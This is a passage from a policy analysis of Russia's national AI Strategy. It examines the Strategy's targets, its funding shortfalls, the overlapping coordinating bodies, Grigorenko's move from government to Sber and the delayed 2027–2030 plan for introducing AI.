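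Research publications are the best-documented success. Russian researchers published 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals in 2024 and 111 papers at the highest-rated conferences, against a target of 90 for each, according to the science ministry's notice *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. The targets came from the federal project that ended that year. The ministry of economic development's 2019 draft had instead set a target of 3,200 indexed articles of any quality. The later measure is better because it rewards quality more than quantity, but beating the journal target by more than 80% also suggests that the target was cautious.

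### Do the numbers answer CSET's criticism?

CSET criticised the 2019 Strategy for its vague targets and missing budget, and for having no concrete deadlines or enforcement mechanisms. The Strategy named a coordinating commission but not its head, its members or the body it reported to. CSET expected this lack of accountability to cause delays.

CSET was a little harsh about deadlines, since the original strategy had goals for 2024 and 2030. The weakness was that goals such as a "significant increase" by 2024 gave no way to judge whether they had been met. The revision largely fixes this for 2030, but it creates a new gap because a target six years away makes failure hard to spot early. Decree 124 also set a nearer, administrative deadline, requiring AI development to be part of the national data economy programme by 1 July 2024.

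The budget criticism still applies because the 850 billion roubles is a target for investment in AI, not a sum the state has promised. Mishustin announced 5.2 billion roubles of federal support for 2024, about 4% of the investment baseline for 2022. Companies, including state-controlled ones, would have to supply most of the rest, much as CSET had predicted.

Enforcement has improved more outside the Strategy than in it. By June 2026, according to Grigorenko, 20 federal bodies had nearly 200 targets for introducing AI in 13 sectors by the end of the year. These targets are closer to what CSET wanted than anything in the 2019 text, because they tie results to agencies. But the agencies enter their own results in a state information system, another government body, the Analytical Center, helps to check them, and the targets measure the introduction of AI, which is easier to achieve than a benefit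 from it. There is still no single official who can be held responsible if the country misses a national target, such as those for public trust or the contribution to GDP.

### Domestic models and data centres after the revision

Since 2024 Putin has added to the Strategy through speeches and instructions but has not so far replaced its targets. At AI Journey in November 2025 he called for a full range of national language models, both general and small industry-specific ones, which Russian specialists would train and control "at all stages". He also called for infrastructure to go with them: electronic components, data centres and computing power with a stable energy supply. He repeated the 11 trillion rouble goal, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. Control "at all stages" is a stricter idea of sovereignty than the one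 in paragraph 19, where the aim is to use predominantly domestic technology, which leaves room for some foreign components.

The following month the Kremlin published an instruction for the government to consider creating a national supercomputing centre (AK&M's *Vladimir Putin instructed the Cabinet of Ministers* (2025)), but this did not commit anyone to building it.

On 30 September 2026, the Kremlin published instructions following an August meeting of the president's science and education council. They require the government to organise the central collection, processing and supply of scientific and technical information for training "sovereign and (or) national" large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and to change the rules where necessary, according to the state news site Vesti. By 1 March 2027, the government must also create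 a mechanism for scientists to use domestic AI models in research, and it may set up an experimental legal regime for AI in Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea, the magazine Profile reported.

Central collection could help Russian developers, who have less Russian-language text to train on than American competitors have in English. It could also favour companies whose models officials recognise as sovereign or national, and Sber, which develops GigaChat, is an obvious candidate. On 26 November 2026, again at Sber's conference, Putin asked the government and business to propose further ways of developing sovereign AI, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

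## Which officials and bodies run the Strategy

Most of the officials who launched the Strategy left their posts within about three months of Decree 490. Economy Minister Maxim Oreshkin had co-chaired the new AI subcommission with Gref since November 2019, and Deputy Prime Minister Akimov had been the cabinet's main spokesman on AI. In January 2020 Putin appointed a new government under Mikhail Mishustin. Maxim Reshetnikov became economy minister and so replaced Oreshkin as co-chair, while Gref stayed on. Maksut Shadayev took over the Ministry of Digital Development, and Akimov left the cabinet.

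Oreshkin is now a deputy head of the Presidential Administration, where he is more involved with AI than he was as a minister.

### The AI subcommission

The Government Commission on Digital Development coordinates the Strategy under Decree 490, but its AI subcommission does the detailed work. By 2026 the subcommission worked mainly on the use of AI across the economy. In September it reviewed performance indicators for 2027–2030, which set out where AI is to be used, what the targets are and who is responsible for meeting them, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

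The newspaper got its information from the office of Dmitry Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister and head of the government staff. He was evidently the senior cabinet member on the subject, ranking above the economy minister who had co-chaired the subcommission at the start. It is unclear whether Gref was still a co-chair by then.

### Two ministries

The Ministry of Economic Development was initially responsible for most of the work. It prepared the federal project, coordinated the roadmap with Sber and supervised the AI Alliance. The Ministry of Digital Development was in charge of the wider digital programme that included the AI project, which helps explain why outsiders named different ministries as the leader.

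By late 2025 the digital ministry had a more direct role. According to *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), the Russian law firm KKMP's summary of a Putin speech, the government had set up an analytical centre for AI formally under the ministry's control. Putin mentioned the centre only to say that it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry.

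It is less clear when, or whether, the federal project itself passed from the economy ministry to the digital ministry. Decree 124 required the national data economy programme, which the digital ministry leads, to include AI from mid-2024. But one ministry can manage a project inside another's programme, so this doesn't prove that the economy ministry gave up the project. Both ministers still deal with AI. Shadayev attended the presidential commission's July 2026 meeting, and he and Reshetnikov were both at Sber's conference in November.

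### Much less money than planned

The public money that officials announced for AI fell sharply after 2019.

| Date | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Up to 90 billion roubles | Akimov's estimate for a six-year federal project |
| October 2019 | 111 billion roubles | The economy ministry's draft project, up to 2024 |
| January 2021 | About 16 billion roubles ($217 million) | Budget money for AI in 2021–2023, in draft resolutions |
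| 2024 | 5.2 billion roubles | Federal support that Mishustin announced for the year |

The last two sums total about 21 billion roubles, roughly a fifth of the October 2019 proposal, though the comparison is rough because the later figures may leave out parts of the project. All four figures are plans or announcements, so finding out what the state actually spent would require the budget's execution reports or an audit by the Accounts Chamber, Russia's state audit body.

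Companies spend far more on AI than the government does. Large businesses could spend 357 billion roubles on it in 2027, about double the earlier level, according to a forecast that Vesti reported in October 2026. Because the government spends so little of its own money, it has to rely mostly on targets, rules and pressure. Who can give orders to whom therefore matters more than it would in a well-funded programme.

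### The presidential commission

On 19 November 2025, at Sber's AI Journey conference, Putin told the government and the Presidential Administration to create a headquarters for the AI industry. According to KKMP, he wanted a body that could set tasks, get them done and check the results. A centre under one ministry was poorly suited to this because a minister has no authority over other ministers, the central bank or governors.

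Putin created the presidential commission in February 2026. Its purpose is to define strategic approaches and coordinate how state policy on AI is made and carried out, according to the Russian president's website. The business daily Kommersant reports that it coordinates the work of the authorities, the central bank and other organisations, and that its members include representatives of Sber and Yandex.

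The first co-chairs were Oreshkin, for the Presidential Administration, and Grigorenko, for the government. This matched Putin's instruction, which he had addressed to both. No company had a co-chair, so on paper Sber ranks lower in the presidential commission than it did in the 2019 subcommission, where Gref shared the chair with a minister.

The commission first met on 15 May 2026. Participants discussed international cooperation and how to sell Russian AI abroad, made some decisions on both, and reviewed progress on the national plan. In its account, the Kremlin also described the products of Sberbank and Yandex as among the best in the world, though both companies sit on the commission.

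The next meeting was due in June but took place on 15 July, with proposals for introducing AI on the agenda. Those present included Gref, Finance Minister Anton Siluanov, Industry Minister Anton Alikhanov and Moscow Region Governor Andrei Vorobyov. Tigran Khudaverdyan, an adviser to Yandex's chief executive, and Tatyana Kim, who heads the online marketplace Wildberries, also attended. *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (President of Russia, 2026) contains the photographs and captions.

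With that attendance, the commission could settle a dispute between, say, the finance ministry and a technology company in one meeting. But it met only twice in its first five months, which is slow for a headquarters, so daily management has to happen in the ministries and the government's own subcommission.

### Two coordinators with nearly the same job

The presidential commission coordinates the authorities and organisations that work on AI. The government commission already had this task, so the two mandates overlap almost completely.

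Unlike the other body, the presidential commission includes the president's own staff, and its remit explicitly covers the central bank, which is not part of the cabinet. It also has more political weight and would very probably prevail if the two disagreed, because the president has the last word over the cabinet.

The national plan best shows how the two bodies have shared the work. The presidential commission reviewed the plan's progress in May, and the AI subcommission went through the indicators in September. This looks like a workable division, in which the Kremlin's body sets the direction and the cabinet's body handles the detail. It may have depended a good deal on Grigorenko, who co-chaired the commission and whose office spoke for the subcommission.

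### Grigorenko leaves for Sber

That link ended in October 2026, when a government reshuffle announced on the 19th replaced three deputy prime ministers, including Grigorenko. Three days later Sber said that its supervisory board would consider him for deputy chairman of the management board, according to Kommersant. His responsibilities would include relations with the federal government and the regions, as well as digitalisation and the use of AI in the public sector. Gref said the appointment would help develop a "systematic dialogue" with the state. The supervisory board had approved the appointment by 11 November, Vedomosti reported.

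Grigorenko thus went from supervising the ministries' AI targets to a job at Sber, which sells AI, and his new work includes AI for the same ministries. He knows which agencies are behind on their targets, what the draft national plan will require of them and how officials arrived at the figures. As far as is publicly known, nobody at Sber's competitors has comparable knowledge. The move gives Sber an advantage that its seat on the commission alone would not, though nothing in these reports suggests that he broke a rule by moving.

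Grigorenko formally remained a co-chair of the presidential commission for about two weeks after Sber's board approved him. Putin removed him on 26 November, by a decree that took effect the same day.

The same decree made Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko co-chair in his place. Chernyshenko was responsible for digital development in Mishustin's first cabinet, from 2020 to 2024, before Grigorenko took over that work. According to Kommersant, the decree concerns only the presidential commission. It is unclear whether Chernyshenko has also taken over the AI subcommission, though he would be the obvious person to lead the cabinet's work on AI. If someone else has taken it over, the two coordinating bodies no longer have a leader in common.

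### The national plan

In the November 2025 speech, Putin also asked the government and regional heads for a national plan to introduce generative AI, with versions for individual industries and regions. Ministries and agencies were to report by March 2026 on how AI was being used. KKMP noted that the speed at which regions introduced AI was to become the most important indicator in their annual digital ranking.

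Putin's formal instruction, No. Pr-22 of 3 January 2026, was broader and called for a 2027–2030 plan covering AI technologies in general. The plan was to cover their use in the economy, social services and public administration, at federal and regional level. A plan limited to generative AI would have left out much of what factories and hospitals use, such as systems that detect faults or analyse medical scans.

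Grigorenko described the plan in October as about 170 measures, each with yearly metrics and an expected effect. In September he had said the plan also named the responsible agencies and would let officials judge AI's real effect instead of counting new products. If the final text lets officials do this, it will fix the main weakness of the agencies' existing targets, which is that they cover only the introduction of AI.

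In the interview, he said the government would adopt the plan "within the next month". Vedomosti and Vesti both reported on 8 October, more precisely than he had put it, that adoption would come by the end of the month. He added that it had to happen in 2026 because officials were already drawing up budgets for the plan, and said that many of the measures had in effect begun. Eleven days later he was no longer in the government, and both the reported deadline and his own passed without adoption.

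Mishustin announced on 24 November that a draft was ready. He said the measures should improve the quality of goods and services, save time and reduce financial and administrative costs, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. Vesti reported that he also called for wider use of AI agents, which can take on complex, multi-step tasks, and said Russia had the whole technological chain it needed to build world-class models. His claim about the technological chain is hard to reconcile with Decree 124, in which Putin acknowledged a shortage of computing power.

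Two days later, at AI Journey, Putin proposed to "approve" the plan. Kommersant paraphrased this as adjusting it, which would imply that a plan was already in force, but the direct quotation in Балакирев (2026), *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, uses the verb *utverdit*, to approve. On 1 December, on the site of the newspaper Zavtra, the economist Mikhail Delyagin still called the plan a draft. The plan had therefore very probably not been adopted by early December, a month before it is supposed to start.

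The delay may affect funding. Work on the federal budget had entered its final stage by 11 November, according to a headline in Vedomosti. Measures the ministries had already budgeted for should still be funded. Anything officials add to the draft in December will probably have to wait or draw on money meant for something else.

Delyagin also gives figures that he appears to have taken from Mishustin's session. Sales of services for developing and introducing AI reached almost 37 billion roubles in 2025, three times the 2022 level, and organisations' investment in AI doubled over the same period. On those numbers, sales need to grow by about 10% a year to reach the Strategy's target of 60 billion by 2030, while investment is much further from its target.

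### A strategy to 2036?

On 26 November Putin also proposed updating the Strategy. He described it as running to 2036, although the current text ends in 2030. He most likely meant that the new edition should run to 2036, which is also the furthest date in the national development goals he set in May 2024. If the Strategy's three-year revision cycle restarted with Decree 124, the next edition is due in February 2027.

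His reason was that AI had reached a new level of autonomy. He said management, production, the economy and social services should all change so that people and autonomous systems could work together. Kommersant also reported proposals that day to build data centres through public-private partnerships, develop large and small nuclear power stations for AI, and let people choose between AI models in their operating systems.

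The audience included most of the people who would have to act on this. Gref, Oreshkin, Reshetnikov, Chernyshenko and Shadayev attended, as did Grigorenko, whom the news agency Prime listed as a former deputy prime minister.

| Role | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | President Putin | Approves and amends the Strategy; issues instructions |
| Decides | Presidential commission (co-chairs Oreshkin and Chernyshenko) | Sets strategic approaches; coordinates the authorities, the central bank and companies |
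| Decides | Government (Prime Minister Mishustin) | Drafts the budget and the national plan |
| Funds | Parliament, with the Finance Ministry (Siluanov) | Parliament passes the budget that the government proposes |
| Funds | Companies, including Sber | Provide most of the investment |
| Carries out | Government Commission on Digital Development and its AI subcommission | Coordinate the participants; review indicators |
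| Carries out | Ministry of Economic Development (Reshetnikov) | Prepared the federal project; works with the AI Alliance |
| Carries out | Ministry of Digital Development (Shadayev) | Leads the data economy programme; has formal control of the analytical centre |
| Carries out | Other federal agencies and the regions | Introduce AI and report on their targets |
| Advises | AI Alliance (supervisory board chairman Vedyakhin, of Sber) | Helps to plan, monitor and revise the Strategy |
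| Advises | Sber and Yandex | Take part in the presidential commission |
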